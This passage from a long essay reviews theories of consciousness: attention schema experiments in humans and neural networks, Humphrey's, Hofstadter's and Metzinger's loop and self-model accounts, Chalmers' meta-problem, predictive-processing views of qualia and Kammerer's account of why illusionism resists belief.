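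Graziano also thinks that modelling one's own attention helps one understand other people's. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) compared five ways of connecting attention to an internal model in agents that had to cooperate, for example to avoid randomly moving ghosts. The agents that did best had a model that predicted the results of their attention and could switch off parts of that attention. Liu and colleagues called these results preliminary and the advantage marginal.

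In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) found larger effects. They first trained networks to sort images into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Half of the networks also learned to predict their own attention. They then recorded how a "sender" network had distributed its attention over each image, and scrambled half of the recordings. A "receiver" network had to learn to tell the real recordings from the scrambled ones, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

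| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% correct | 70.6% correct |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% correct | 52.8% correct |

A schema helped the receiver somewhat, but it mattered much more whether the sender had one. Farrell and colleagues suggest that networks that learn to predict themselves also become more regular, which makes them easier for others to predict. But the networks with a schema also had layers that switched off some of their attention completely, and a simpler explanation may be that this left a more distinctive pattern in the recordings. If so, the advantage would come partly from how the networks controlled attention rather than from modelling it.

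The schema did not significantly change how well the networks classified images, but it helped in a game where two networks coloured in a picture together and lost points if they chose the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.91 for mixed pairs and 1.76 for pairs without schemas. Again, the main benefit seemed to be that a network with a schema was easier for its partner to predict. For practical applications, *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) describes a way to build an attention schema into transformers, the type of network used in chatbots.

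### How attention behaves without awareness

Graziano argues that any animal able to direct its own attention must have an attention schema, and he guesses that most mammals and birds have one. The experiments with artificial agents do not show that a schema is necessary, since Piefke's agent needed almost no attention schema when its attention was easy to locate. We need evidence from people to find out whether human brains contain one.

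Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016), in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, looked for signs that people lack a model of their attention when they attend to something without being aware of it. When the brain lacks a working model of the arm, the arm wobbles, has trouble leaving a wrong position, and is too easily moved by outside forces. The researchers predicted that attention without awareness would have three similar faults.

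In their first two experiments, participants looked at the centre of a screen while a white spot flashed on one side. Rings then appeared on both sides. Participants reported seeing the spot 80% of the time when about 50 milliseconds passed between the spot and the rings, but only 30% of the time when the rings followed immediately. Next, a tilted line appeared on one side, and participants had to say quickly which way it tilted. If the spot had drawn their attention, they would respond faster to a line on the same side than to one on the other side, so the difference in reaction time measured attention to the spot even when participants had not seen it.

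In the first experiment, 75 participants also reported after each trial whether they had seen the spot. When the timing made the spot visible, their attention to it stayed fairly steady between 165 and 590 milliseconds after it appeared. When the timing hid the spot, their attention fluctuated, and at 270 milliseconds it was stronger than attention to a visible spot.

In the second experiment, another 75 people did the same task but did not have to report the spot, so they had no reason to keep attending to it. A visible spot drew their attention at first, but after about 485 milliseconds their attention had moved away from it, an effect called inhibition of return. Attention to a hidden spot faded without moving away. The third experiment used a faint dot that its 26 participants sometimes missed. The dot's contrast affected their attention more when they missed it.

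All three predictions came true, but the evidence is not very strong. If awareness made no difference, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time in each of the first two experiments and 3% in the third. In the first two, Webb and colleagues also tested a separate group of only 15 people at each of the five delays.

They considered whether people simply decide to control their attention once they are aware of something, but thought this unlikely because inhibition of return is automatic and the third experiment tested attention only 50 milliseconds after the dot appeared. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because participants presumably took several hundred milliseconds more to respond to the letter they had to identify, which left time for slower processes to have an effect.

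Another possibility is that the brain had better information about the stimuli people saw. Webb and colleagues reply that a stronger signal should have increased attention in all cases, which did not happen. But a signal might have to reach a certain strength before the brain can control attention to it, and might produce awareness at about the same strength. Awareness and control would then occur together even if neither depended on a model of attention.

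The same problem affects an older experiment by Yoshiaki Tsushima and colleagues (2006), which Thorat and Chopra consider particularly informative in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026). Participants had to pick out digits from a stream of letters while dots moved in the background. When 5% of the dots moved in the same direction, too few for people to tell the direction, performance dropped sharply. When 20% did, people could tell the direction, but the dots no longer measurably distracted them. Tsushima's team then lowered the contrast of the dots, so that more of them had to move together before people could tell the direction. The percentage that was most distracting rose as well.

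This result is hard to explain if stronger distractions are always harder to resist. It suggests that people can suppress a distraction better once they can perceive it. But Thorat and Chopra point out that the result doesn't show that awareness causes the improvement, since a common process might cause both. Human brains may well contain a model of attention, but these experiments support its existence only indirectly. They show that attention changes in the ways one would expect if the model were missing, but those changes could have other explanations.

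### From the model to experience

There is even less evidence that people report the contents of this model as experience. Thorat and Chopra think that Graziano's account of attention control is much better developed than his account of why people describe consciousness as they do. They warn that evidence for one part of a theory need not support the others. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, an AI that told its user that it felt it had a mind focusing on the user's words might be reporting its attention schema, just as people do. But the networks in these experiments only moved spotlights, classified images and played games. They did not describe themselves, so the experiments could not show whether an attention schema would lead a system to talk about awareness. A more direct test would change the model without changing attention and check whether people or machines then described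 their experience differently.

The evidence also leaves open whether the model represents attention or something else. Several critics asked Graziano why he did not propose a schema of memory, decision-making or the mind as a whole. He agrees that the brain must model many aspects of itself, but replies that only attention is so closely linked to awareness. People can be aware of a memory or a decision, but awareness does not vary with either.

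Awareness seems to help people judge how reliable their perceptions are, as well as control their attention. Thorat and Chopra discuss GY, a man with blindsight, who judged the positions of visual patterns about equally well in his normal field of vision (76% correct) and his blind field (79%), but reported seeing them on 43% of normal-field trials and only 3% of blind-field trials. When he bet on whether his answers were correct, his bets matched his accuracy better in the normal field, with a correlation of 0.52 compared with 0.30 in the blind field. This evidence comes from a single patient, but it fits the idea Thorat and Chopra raise that the brain has a more general system for modelling its own processes.

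A more serious objection is that a model can leave out physical details without describing its object as non-physical. Graziano thinks awareness seems immaterial because the attention schema leaves out the physical details of attention. But the arm schema leaves out proteins and muscle attachments, and nobody thinks their arm is immaterial. Thorat and Chopra report that Chalmers and the philosopher François Kammerer have made closely related criticisms. An incomplete model may explain why people describe awareness incompletely, but not why experience seems impossible to reduce to anything physical or why that impression is so compelling.

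Graziano could reply that the two schemas leave out different amounts. The arm schema represents something with shape and weight, and people can check it by looking at their arms. The attention schema represents something without shape or weight that can take hold of a burger, a sound or a memory, and nobody can check it by looking. This difference helps explain why people do not recognise awareness as a brain process, but not why many still find the idea incredible after hearing the theory. People seem to have little trouble believing that *attention* is a brain process, even though they cannot observe its neurons either.

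Another objection is that the theory does not explain why seeing red differs from feeling pain. Graziano accepts this. The attention schema is meant to explain what all experiences have in common, which is that people claim to have them. He compares it to the spark plugs in a car, which are essential but not the whole engine. The differences between experiences come from other models, such as the models of colour and pain. He suggests that the look of a burger's colour comes from combining the visual model of the burger with the attention schema.

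This division of labour is reasonable, and the quality spaces discussed earlier could help explain why red seems closer to orange than to blue. But it leaves much of the problem of qualia to other theories. People puzzled by consciousness often ask why red looks the way it does or why pain hurts, and the attention schema would attach the same "I am aware of" to both. Thorat and Chopra point out that a theory of pain also has to explain how hurting differs from merely detecting and avoiding damage.

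## Feedback loops and self-models

If experience seems unearthly because the brain monitors itself, this monitoring must differ from how the brain monitors an arm. The neuropsychologist Nicholas Humphrey, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger have all tried to explain the difference with a loop, though they have different kinds of loop in mind.

### Three meanings of recursion

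People use "recursion" for at least three arrangements:

- *Feedback*: the output of a process returns to an earlier stage and changes what happens there. A thermostat switches on the heating, and the warmer air changes the thermostat's next reading.
- *Re-representation*: one representation is about another, as when a photograph shows a painting of a horse.
- *Self-inclusion*: a model covers the system that contains it, as when a map in a town square has a dot marking the map's own location.

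Feedback can occur without self-representation, and representation can occur without feedback. A thermostat regulates temperature through feedback but has no representation of its own readings, while a photograph of a painting represents the painting without altering it. Self-representation can also be very limited. A "you are here" dot on a map marks where the map is but not what is on it. A map that showed its own contents in full would need a smaller map inside it, another inside that, and so on without end. Any practical model must therefore represent itself in a much simpler form.

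Higher-order theories of consciousness depend on re-representation. Humphrey's theory depends mainly on feedback, and the theories of Hofstadter and Metzinger depend mainly on self-inclusion.

### From wriggles to sensations

Humphrey, who discovered blindsight in monkeys, thinks sensations began as actions. A primitive animal responded to light or touch at its surface with a wriggle of acceptance or rejection. The command for the wriggle depended on what the stimulus was, where it was and whether it was good or bad for the animal, so the command carried information about all three. According to Closer to Truth's *Humphrey’s Mental Representations and Brain Attractors*, a summary that Humphrey checked in January 2024, animals later began to monitor a copy of the command, which gave them a simple representation of what was happening to them.

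So far the account involves only monitoring. Humphrey then supposes that the wriggles stopped being useful while the information in the commands remained valuable. Over many generations the commands travelled shorter distances towards the body surface, until the whole response took place inside the brain. His short essay *Thinking About Feeling* says that in humans the response signals reach only the sensory cortex, where they interact with incoming signals from the sense organs and form a loop. Activity in the loop stretches a momentary stimulus into what Humphrey calls the "thick moment" of the present. A person has a sensation by monitoring this prolonged response. Someone who looks at a red screen is, in his word, "redding".

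The philosopher John Searle, who reviewed Humphrey's book *Seeing Red* for The New York Review of Books in 2006, objected that seeing red, unlike waving or shouting, is not up to him. This is not a strong objection, because the original wriggles were presumably as involuntary as a blink. Searle's main complaint was that Humphrey listed internal loops, feedback and self-monitoring without explaining how any of them produces a subjective feel.

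### The impossible triangle

Humphrey (2008), in *Getting the Measure of Consciousness*, thinks this is the wrong thing to ask for. He compares qualia with the impossible triangle (or Penrose triangle), whose three bars seem to join in a way that no solid object could. A carpenter can make a wooden object that looks exactly like this triangle from one position, but from anywhere else it looks like an odd shape with a gap in it. It would be pointless to ask how the impossible triangle can exist, but we can usefully ask how the wooden object makes people see one.

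Likewise, Humphrey wants to explain why people have the impression that qualia exist. The internal response corresponds to the wooden object. It is a brain process that seems to have phenomenal properties when its owner monitors it, which makes it an example of what Frankish calls a quasi-phenomenal property. Humphrey thinks the bad question is so persistent because people can't look at their own sensations from another side, as they can with the wooden object. He also expects the brain activity behind consciousness to look unremarkable to neuroscientists, because they observe it from outside.

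The comparison also shows what is missing from the theory. The wooden object fools people because their visual system assumes that ends which meet in the image also meet in space. A similar explanation of qualia would have to identify an assumption in introspection that makes a loop in the brain seem immaterial. Humphrey admits that he does not know how the trick works. His guess is that feedback circuits settle into attractors, or stable patterns of activity, that take more than four dimensions to describe. He illustrates this with an attractor of the kind produced by the Mackey–Glass equation:

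dx/dt = βx(t − τ) / (1 + x(t − τ)ⁿ) − γx(t)

Here the rate at which x changes depends on its present value and its value a time τ ago, while β, γ and n are constants. Predicting what x will do next therefore requires knowing every value it has had during the last period τ. This is in effect an infinite list of numbers, each of which counts as a dimension. A loop in which signals take time to return can easily have infinitely many dimensions in this sense.

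However, Michael Mackey and Leon Glass introduced the equation in 1977 to model processes such as the production of white blood cells, which people don't usually regard as otherworldly. "Dimensions" here are just the numbers needed to describe a state. Humphrey still needs to explain why a brain that monitored such a state would represent it as immaterial rather than just complicated.

### Evidence for the evolutionary story

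Humphrey doubts that such an elaborate effect could have evolved by accident. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had complained that consciousness seems "chronically unemployed", because as far as anybody knows we could do everything we do without it. Humphrey replies that consciousness may motivate people to do things they could already do. He thinks natural selection favoured it because it "makes life more worth living".

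*Phenomenal Consciousness as an Evolutionary Invention* (Marcinčinová, 2024) distinguishes three benefits of phenomenal consciousness in Humphrey's later work. People enjoy having sensations, so they want to live rather than merely avoid death. They project the qualities of their sensations onto the things around them, which makes the world seem worth exploring. They also come to see themselves and others as selves whose lives matter, which helps them understand other people.

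This is a good answer to Fodor, since selection can act on motives as well as abilities, but the evidence that it did so here is thin. Humphrey relies partly on H.D., a woman blind since childhood who had eye surgery in her twenties. Her visual cortex no longer worked, but after the operation she could recognise objects and find her way around. She still insisted that she was blind, and she became depressed. Humphrey thinks she had regained visual perception without visual sensation, and that sensation was what had mattered to her.

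H.D.'s disappointment may have other explanations. Richard Gregory and Jean Wallace (1963) described S.B., a man who regained his sight at 52 after being blind since infancy. He saw consciously, yet he also became depressed. Even if H.D. did miss visual sensation, she may not have missed its seeming immaterial. Pleasant sensations would give an animal a reason to go on living whether or not they seemed immaterial. Belief in souls might well add to that reason, but Humphrey regards the way of life built around it as largely a human cultural invention, so it cannot explain why the loops evolved in other animals.

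A separate part of the theory has better evidence, the claim that sensation (what is happening to me) and perception (what is out there) are different processes. In his 2000 response to critics, *In Reply*, Humphrey points to patients with colour agnosia, who still experience colours but cannot judge what colour an object is. Some people with blindsight have the opposite problem and perceive without sensation, so each process seems able to survive without the other. Humphrey adds that many three-year-olds can tell the colour of a ball by looking at it, but do not know whether to look or feel to find out the colour of a ball in a bag.

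Humphrey concluded that all perception is unconscious, but Searle answered that blindsight supports only the claim that some of it is. Blindsight provides poor information, and nobody expects a totally blind person to drive across a country with it. *Only mammals and birds are sentient*, an online post about Humphrey's views, raises the possibility that a patient called D.B. was conscious of what he saw but could not describe it because his visual awareness was not connected to his speech.

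Searle also challenged Humphrey with the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. The image at the eye stays the same, so on Humphrey's view the viewer's consciousness should too. Humphrey conceded that something does change, and suggested that it might be the feeling of preparing to reach for the cube differently. Even if he is right about this and about patients, these findings concern how sensation works today, and would be just as likely if sensation had never been a wriggle. Humphrey presents his history of sensation as speculation, and nothing so far favours it over others.

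### Phenomenal surrealism

Humphrey later stopped calling consciousness an illusion. In *Redder than Red* (2016), he argues that sensations represent a person's "take" on a stimulus, including how they feel about it. Because this relationship is real, he holds that the sensation represents it as "super-real" rather than misrepresenting it, a position he named phenomenal surrealism. He also thought the word "illusion" was bad politics because it invited ridicule.

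Frankish sees two ways to read Humphrey's account of sensations. On the first, which is still illusionist, sensations represent real responses in the brain by depicting them as simple feels that do not exist. Frankish stresses that this distortion might be useful, just as a performance of *King Lear* affects people more than a pile of sociological reports about parents and children. On the second, which is realist, representing a response also creates a real feel, and Humphrey would then need to explain how this happens. Frankish thinks the illusionist reading fits better, though he admits that some of Humphrey's remarks suggest the realist one.

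The summary from January 2024 separates two stages more sharply. The brain first gathers sensory information, which Humphrey compares to a text, and then interprets it. Phenomenal properties arise only in the interpretation. This makes it clearer why we should not expect to find redness in the neurons. It also makes the loop less important. Readers can imagine a dragon even though the printed words don't resemble one, so if qualia come from the interpretation, it is unclear why the text needs to be a loop with an exotic attractor.

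### Hofstadter's strange loop

Hofstadter presented his idea of the strange loop in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and returned to it in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). An ordinary loop forms when a video camera points at the screen showing its own picture, producing a corridor of screens within screens. The camera has no concept of a screen or a camera, so nothing in the system recognises what the picture shows. A strange loop also crosses levels. Closer to Truth's *Hofstadter's Strange Loops* describes it as a series of shifts that feel like moving up a hierarchy but lead back to the start.

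His main example comes from the logician Kurt Gödel. *Principia Mathematica*, by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, contains a formal system, PM, for proving mathematical statements. Gödel gave every formula a number, so that some statements about numbers are also statements about formulas. He then constructed a formula G for which

G ↔ ¬Provable(⌜G⌝)

where ⌜G⌝ is the number of G. In other words, G is true if and only if PM contains no proof of G. If PM is consistent, it contains no such proof, and G is true. A system for reasoning about numbers has turned out to be able to describe itself, though nobody added anything to it for that purpose.

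Hofstadter thinks something similar happens in a brain. Its "symbols" are patterns of activity that stand for categories such as dogs or birthdays. A person's own body, habits and wishes figure in almost everything that happens to them, so the brain develops a rich symbol for the person too. People have no access to their neurons, so they explain what they do in terms of this symbol, as in "I left because I was bored." Such explanations usually work, and each success makes the "I" seem more real. Hofstadter calls the "I" a myth or mirage that people cannot do without. According to Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind*, a fly presumably has too few symbols for this to happen.

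This is a plausible account of how a system could come to believe it has an inner self that causes its actions. Hofstadter also believes that explaining the self explains consciousness. *Going loopy over consciousness*, a review in Physics World, objected that most conscious thought is not about oneself, and that Gödel's formulas refer to themselves without being conscious. In *What Am I?*, Blackmore (2007) pointed out that people who are absorbed in an activity or completely still report losing the sense of self while their experience becomes clearer. Looking at her cat in the morning sun, she wondered how it helped to say that a strange loop was having the visual experience.

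Hofstadter can answer the point about formulas, since a formula has no growing stock of symbols linked to perception and action. He could also say that the self-symbol shapes a person's thinking even when they are not thinking about themselves. But he has no separate account of how things look. Numéro Cinq (2010) notes that he uses "self", "soul", "I" and "consciousness" as synonyms, and one chapter of his book is titled "Consciousness = Thinking". He would need to argue for that equation to persuade anyone who thinks that seeing a bright colour involves more than thinking.

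### Metzinger's transparent self-model

In *Being No One* (2003), Metzinger argues that there are no selves, only self-models. A person's self-model represents their body, feelings, thoughts and place in the world. It is *transparent*, like a clean window that we see through without noticing the glass. A representation is transparent if introspection can access its content but not the processing that produced it, so the system cannot recognise it as a representation and takes its content to be simply there. A person with a transparent self-model therefore takes themselves to *be* the self it represents. Lucid dreams are a partial exception to transparency, because the dreamer realises that their own mind is producing the scene.

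Metzinger's account involves self-inclusion, but transparency is a lack of re-representation, since the system does not represent its model as a model. Adding another level of monitoring might therefore weaken the effect. Transparency also helps explain why readers whom Metzinger convinces still have the impression of a self, since they still have no introspective access to how the model arises.

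Bigna Lenggenhager, Metzinger and colleagues tested how easily the self-model can go wrong in *Video Ergo Sum* (2007). Participants wore goggles that showed them their own back, filmed from behind, while an experimenter stroked it. If they saw each stroke at the same time as they felt it, they tended to feel that the body in front of them was their own. When the experimenters moved them away and asked them to return to where they had stood, they went too far towards that body. People's sense of where they are evidently depends on a model that can be wrong. There could still be a real self, such as the whole person, that the model represents inaccurately.

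Transparency does not explain why experience seems non-physical either. The model of the arm is normally transparent too, and people take the arm to be both real and physical. Metzinger also draws on the philosopher Diana Raffman, who observed that people can tell two very similar reds apart side by side but cannot say later which of them they are seeing. He concludes that people have no lasting concepts of such shades, so they cannot identify or describe them through introspection. This is another explanation of why the finest qualities are ineffable, but it does not explain why they seem to be of a special kind.

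### Where the loops fall short

| Author | Feedback | Re-representation | Self-inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphrey | Essential: responses alter the incoming signal | The brain monitors and interprets its response | A result: the sense of a self worth preserving |
| Hofstadter | Actions and their results keep changing the self-symbol | Symbols can stand for other symbols | Essential: the symbol "I" |
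| Metzinger | Not essential to transparency | Missing where the model is transparent | Essential: the self-model |

Feedback alone cannot be enough for even the appearance of consciousness. Thermostats use feedback, and so do the brainstem circuits that regulate blood pressure without producing any sensation. Each of the three authors can answer that he means a more specific arrangement. But then the additional conditions have to explain the appearance, and Humphrey's are the least developed part of his theory.

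The difficulty is greater for a simpler view from a participant in an online discussion of the neuroscientist Anil Seth's work. The participant proposed that some neurons "sense" themselves by receiving their own output as input, and that other neurons interpret the resulting signals as qualia. The participant added that qualia are not things, but what we get when we treat observations of mental processes as a thing. A critic replied that this does not help, because we have no reductive explanation of consciousness as a process either. The critic is right that calling consciousness a process does not explain it. The proposal also assumes, without enough support, that feedback amounts to re-representation. A neuron that receives its own output is affected by its earlier activity, but that does not mean that anything represents that activity, let alone represents it as a feeling.

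The philosopher Kastrup (2020) objects more generally in *No ghost, just a shell* that no amount of "feedback, recursion, re-representation" can produce consciousness. An illusionist can reply that the loops only have to produce the belief in qualia, but adding more levels does not obviously help produce that belief either. If a representation of red does not depict the experience as having a special quality, a representation of *that* representation will not depict one either, unless something adds it.

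Gödel's formula shows that a system can acquire a new subject matter by describing itself, and the concept of "I" may well arise in this way. The look of red is harder to explain like this, because red is not obviously about the person who sees it. Humphrey comes closest to an answer, because he holds that a sensation represents how the person is responding. But the cognitive scientist Natika Newton, in an otherwise favourable review of his *Seeing Red*, noted that he had not fully explained how differences between bodily responses could match the differences between sensations such as red and pain.

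Metzinger's *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024) draws on more than 500 reports of "pure awareness", mainly from meditators, many of whom describe being awake without any sense of being someone. If they are right, experience does not require a model of oneself as a subject. The reports rely on introspection and memory, though, so anyone who thinks people are often wrong about their own experience has reason to treat them with caution.

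## Why people judge that consciousness cannot be physical

A self-model may explain why people believe they have experiences, but it doesn't yet explain why many of them then think that no brain process could be an experience. This judgment is the fourth step of the chain.

### What has to be explained

Explaining the judgment is what Chalmers calls the meta-problem of consciousness. His paper of 2018 drew replies from 39 colleagues, according to Closer To Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, and about half of them discussed possible solutions. The paper sets out to explain "problem intuitions", which are dispositions to say or judge that consciousness poses a special problem. Four classes of them are central:

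- *Explanatory*: no account of physical processes, or of what people can do, fully explains consciousness.
- *Metaphysical*: consciousness is not physical, or is one of the basic ingredients of the world.
- *Knowledge*: Mary learns something when she first sees red, and we cannot find out what it is like to be a bat.
- *Modal*: there could be a zombie, or someone who sees red where I see green.

Chalmers regards the first two classes as the most important. He is mainly interested in judgments people make before hearing any philosophical argument.

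The meta-problem is, strictly speaking, one of the easy problems. Saying "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is a behavior, so if physical mechanisms explain everything people do, they explain this too. But Chalmers requires the explanation to be *topic-neutral*, meaning that it may not mention consciousness or related notions such as qualia and awareness. Without this requirement, one could answer that people find consciousness puzzling because they notice that it is. That might be true, but it assumes that realism is correct, and we would have to explain consciousness before we could explain the judgment.

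The rule also affects how we describe the judgments. Many realists, including Chalmers, think only a conscious being can have beliefs about how pain feels. He therefore asks only for an explanation of judgments that even a zombie might make, such as "I have special first-person knowledge of X, and X is hard to explain in physical terms".

A dualist can accept a computational explanation of what people say. Suppose a non-physical mind carries out some computation and affects the brain through the results. We could then explain what the person says by describing the computation, without mentioning what performs it. Physicalists similarly explain behaviour in computational terms without mentioning neurons, and they don't conclude that neurons have no effects.

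### The comparison with beliefs

Any intelligent system needs to keep track of its own states, and problem intuitions might come from the model it uses to do this. Chalmers accepts this as a starting point, but objects that people also represent their own beliefs, which do not puzzle them in the same way. A solution must therefore identify something about how we represent experiences that is missing from how we represent beliefs.

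Several well-known proposals fail this test. One is that our concepts of experience and our concepts of the brain developed separately, so no amount of reasoning leads from one to the other. But our concepts of belief seem just as far removed from our concepts of neurons. In *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019), David Papineau, a physicalist, calls this proposal "highly implausible" as an account of the intuitions.

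Armstrong proposes that people take their mental processes to be non-physical because they fail to perceive them as physical. This proposal faces the same difficulty, since the processes behind beliefs are equally hidden. Chalmers adds that we often see a person whose head is hidden behind someone else's, and that person does not look headless.

A third proposal is that a system may treat its perceptual states as immediately known because it has no further reason to give for reporting them. For example, if we ask a robot why it says that there is a green object in front of it, it can answer that it is visually representing one. If we then ask why it says that it is representing one, it may have no answer. But people also know their beliefs without further reasons. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested in 2000 that perception is special because people can tell directly which sense they are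 using. Chalmers replies that they can tell just as directly whether they believe something or want it.

Language may encourage the idea that experiences contain peculiar objects. Manzotti and Perconti (2026), in *Quining qualia again*, include "linguistic reification" among ten reasons for giving up the concept of qualia, although they do not deny that experiences occur. Someone who says that a tomato looks red may end up talking about "the redness of my experience" as if it were a thing located somewhere. But people also talk about holding, sharing and giving up beliefs, and this has not made beliefs seem unearthly.

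Other philosophers attribute this judgment to a mistake in reasoning. Thinking about pain often involves imagining something like a pang, while thinking about neurons does not, so people may conclude that pain and neural activity must be different things. But people do not reason like this elsewhere. Thinking of "my brother's least favourite state" involves no pang either, yet people readily accept that this state is pain.

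### A sense of direct contact

Chalmers is more hopeful about Pereboom's idea that introspection keeps track of sensory states by labelling them with simple qualities. It suggests why beliefs are different, since we can tell beliefs apart by what they are about and need no such labels. However, many philosophers deny that an experience of green even seems to have a special quality of its own. It seems to be an awareness of green, which vision already attributes to leaves and grass, so introspection might not need a second set of labels.

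Chalmers therefore suggests that introspection also simplifies the relation between a person and what they perceive. Someone who sees a leaf is related to it by a long series of causes and effects, but the introspective model replaces these with a single relation, being aware of the leaf. This resembles Graziano's theory, except that Chalmers thinks the relation being simplified is mental representation in general rather than attention.

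But a model could simplify the relation of believing as well. Chalmers's best answer is that perception, unlike belief, seems to put us in direct contact with the qualities we perceive and with the experience itself. He calls this a sense of acquaintance, and it has two parts. *Presentation* is the impression that an experience is immediately before us, which would explain why people are so certain of having it. *Revelation* is the impression that introspection shows us the full nature of the experience, which would explain why it seems irreducible to anything else.

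Revelation supplies a premise that Armstrong's account lacks:

1. Introspection shows me everything about what my pain is.
2. Introspection does not show me any neurons.
3. So neurons are no part of what my pain is.

The argument needs the first premise, because otherwise introspection might just fail to show the neurons. The conclusion follows once the premise is granted, so people who take it for granted need not be reasoning badly. The premise also distinguishes experiences from beliefs, because hardly anyone supposes that noticing a belief shows them everything about what a belief is. According to Chalmers, some opponents of materialism, such as Philip Goff, identify revelation as the source of their view, while the materialist David Lewis thought it was the central intuition that materialists had to reject.

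We still need to know why a brain would represent its picture of experience as complete. Leaving out details saves effort, but it doesn't require the brain to represent that nothing has been left out. Having no record of a gap doesn't seem to be enough to make a system treat its information as complete. The arm schema has no record of the proteins it omits, yet people don't think they know everything about their arms just from feeling where their arms are. Chalmers admits that his account is in some respects closer to a detailed description of what needs explaining than to an explanation.

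### Qualia as confident guesses

Andy Clark later developed a different answer with the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Sam Wilkinson in *Bayesing Qualia* (2019). It relies on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses at the causes of its sensory signals and revises the guesses that fit badly. Low-level guesses concern things like edges, and high-level guesses concern objects and situations. Clark and his coauthors argue that under evolutionary pressure a brain may come to treat some mid-level guesses as especially certain. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* illustrates the advantage with a predator's red beak. An animal is safer if it doesn't stop to question whether the beak is there.

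*Designs on consciousness* retells one of their examples. When we see a fountain, we assume that it contains water, although it could contain vodka. Suppose, to put invented numbers on this, that the brain gives water a probability of 0.99 and vodka 0.009. Since either would be a clear liquid,

P(clear liquid) = P(water) + P(vodka) = 0.99 + 0.009 = 0.999

If we then learn that the fountain is part of a vodka advertisement, the probabilities might change to 0.299 for water and 0.7 for vodka, which still add up to 0.999. We now think the fountain probably contains vodka, but we are just as sure of the middle-level guess as before.

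Creatures that can think about their own guesses notice that things are not always as they seem. They also find that they cannot get rid of their middle-level guesses, whatever they come to believe about the world. Clark and his co-authors think such creatures will represent these guesses as a special kind of state, separate from the world, and become more and more puzzled by them.

The review *Bayesian theories of consciousness* connects this with Clark's other work on how the brain predicts its own reactions. A person's response to a sweet taste depends on a complex mix of signals from the tongue, the stomach and the muscles. The brain can infer a single hidden variable, sweetness, as the cause of its responses instead of tracking each signal. A variable that summarises so much has no visible parts, so it will seem simple, and it will seem important because it explains so much of what the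 person does in the brain's model.

The account accepts that qualia exist. According to the paper's conclusion, it is "realist in that it identifies qualia with distinctive mid-level sensory states". It is also a form of weak illusionism, because it holds that qualia are inferences that people mistake for raw data.

This partly explains why beliefs are different, since most beliefs about the world are easier to revise than the look of a fountain. Certainty alone is not enough to create the puzzle, because people are just as certain that two and two make four. The puzzle is supposed to come from being certain of how things look while being uncertain of how they are, but this explains only why people distinguish appearance from reality. Someone can be sure that a stick in water looks bent, know that it is straight, and accept that the bent look is something in the brain. To conclude that the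 look could not be in the brain, they would need a further assumption, such as revelation.

*Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) also starts from predictive processing. On this account, the brain infers that an experience is occurring in the same way as it infers that there is a tree or a car, without recognising that it is making an inference. The paper attributes the puzzle to this lack of recognition rather than to the certainty of middle-level guesses. This is close to Metzinger's idea of transparency and has the same weakness, since trees and cars also seem to be simply there, yet they seem physical.

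### Why the illusion resists correction

If phenomenal consciousness is an illusion, people find it unusually hard to accept that it is one. Most people who measure the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure accept that they are equal, even though the lines still look unequal. But many people who know the arguments for illusionism still find it absurd. Kammerer, in *Can you believe it?*, calls the task of explaining this the illusion meta-problem, and thinks illusionists have neglected it.

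Graziano compares resistance to his theory with resistance to Newton's discovery that white light is a mixture of colours. People saw white as pure, so they were strongly disposed to believe that it was. Kammerer replies that the strength of this disposition cannot fully explain the resistance. He is extremely confident that he has two hands, yet he can easily imagine that he has none and is only dreaming of them. But he cannot clearly imagine that he only seems to be having a visual experience of a friend's red dress, because seeming to have the experience already appears to be enough for having it.

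The lack of a worked-out alternative is only part of the problem. Kant could suggest that space is Euclidean only as it appears to us, even though nobody in the eighteenth century could describe a non-Euclidean space. It is harder to say that experience has its qualities only as it appears to us, because appearing to us seems to be a kind of experience already.

Kammerer's solution is that people have an unconscious theory of the mind, which they apply to themselves as well as to others. In his first version, the theory defines a misleading appearance of something as a state that affects us just as a correct appearance of it would, although the thing is absent. For a traveller who sees an imaginary oasis, this makes perfect sense. Applied to pain, it leads to a contradiction:

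1. A misleading appearance of pain would affect me just as a correct one does.
2. When it correctly appears to me that I am in pain, one of the ways in which I am affected is that I am in pain.
3. So a misleading appearance of pain would also involve my being in pain.
4. But an appearance of pain is misleading only if I am not in pain.

The oasis causes no contradiction because it is outside the traveller and so is not one of the ways the traveller is affected.

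Kammerer came to think that the definition in the first step might look arbitrary. *The illusion of conscious experience* (2018) derives the same result from the more general idea that experiences show us things by resembling them. According to the unconscious theory, an experience of a red rose is the inner state that resembles a red rose more than any other state the person could be in. If r(a, x) is how closely state a resembles x, then x appears to a person in state a when

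r(a, x) ≥ r(b, x) for every state b the person could be in

Now let x be an experience, e. Nothing resembles e as closely as e itself, so the person must be in e for e to appear to them. It follows that people who seem to have an experience really have it, and that an experience always appears to the person who has it. Kammerer thinks an innate part of the mind treats both conclusions as true, and that learning about illusionism cannot change that part. He does not believe either conclusion himself, or that experiences actually resemble anything.

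The contradiction depends on this everyday notion of appearing. Scientists could instead define an appearance as a persistent disposition to believe something, whatever else the person knows. People could then appear to themselves to have experiences without having any, so illusionism would be coherent, though still hard to believe.

This theory can explain why beliefs are different. It applies to states that happen to a person, not to judgments or decisions, so it allows that it can seem to someone that they believe in equality when they don't. Most people accept that this happens. The theory also allows for the case of a blindfolded student who is told that a razor is about to cut his throat. He feels an icicle and judges that he is in pain, then realises that he only felt cold. Kammerer counts this as a hasty judgment rather than a false appearance of pain. The distinction is reasonable,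 but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender could call any mistake that people easily imagine a hasty judgment.

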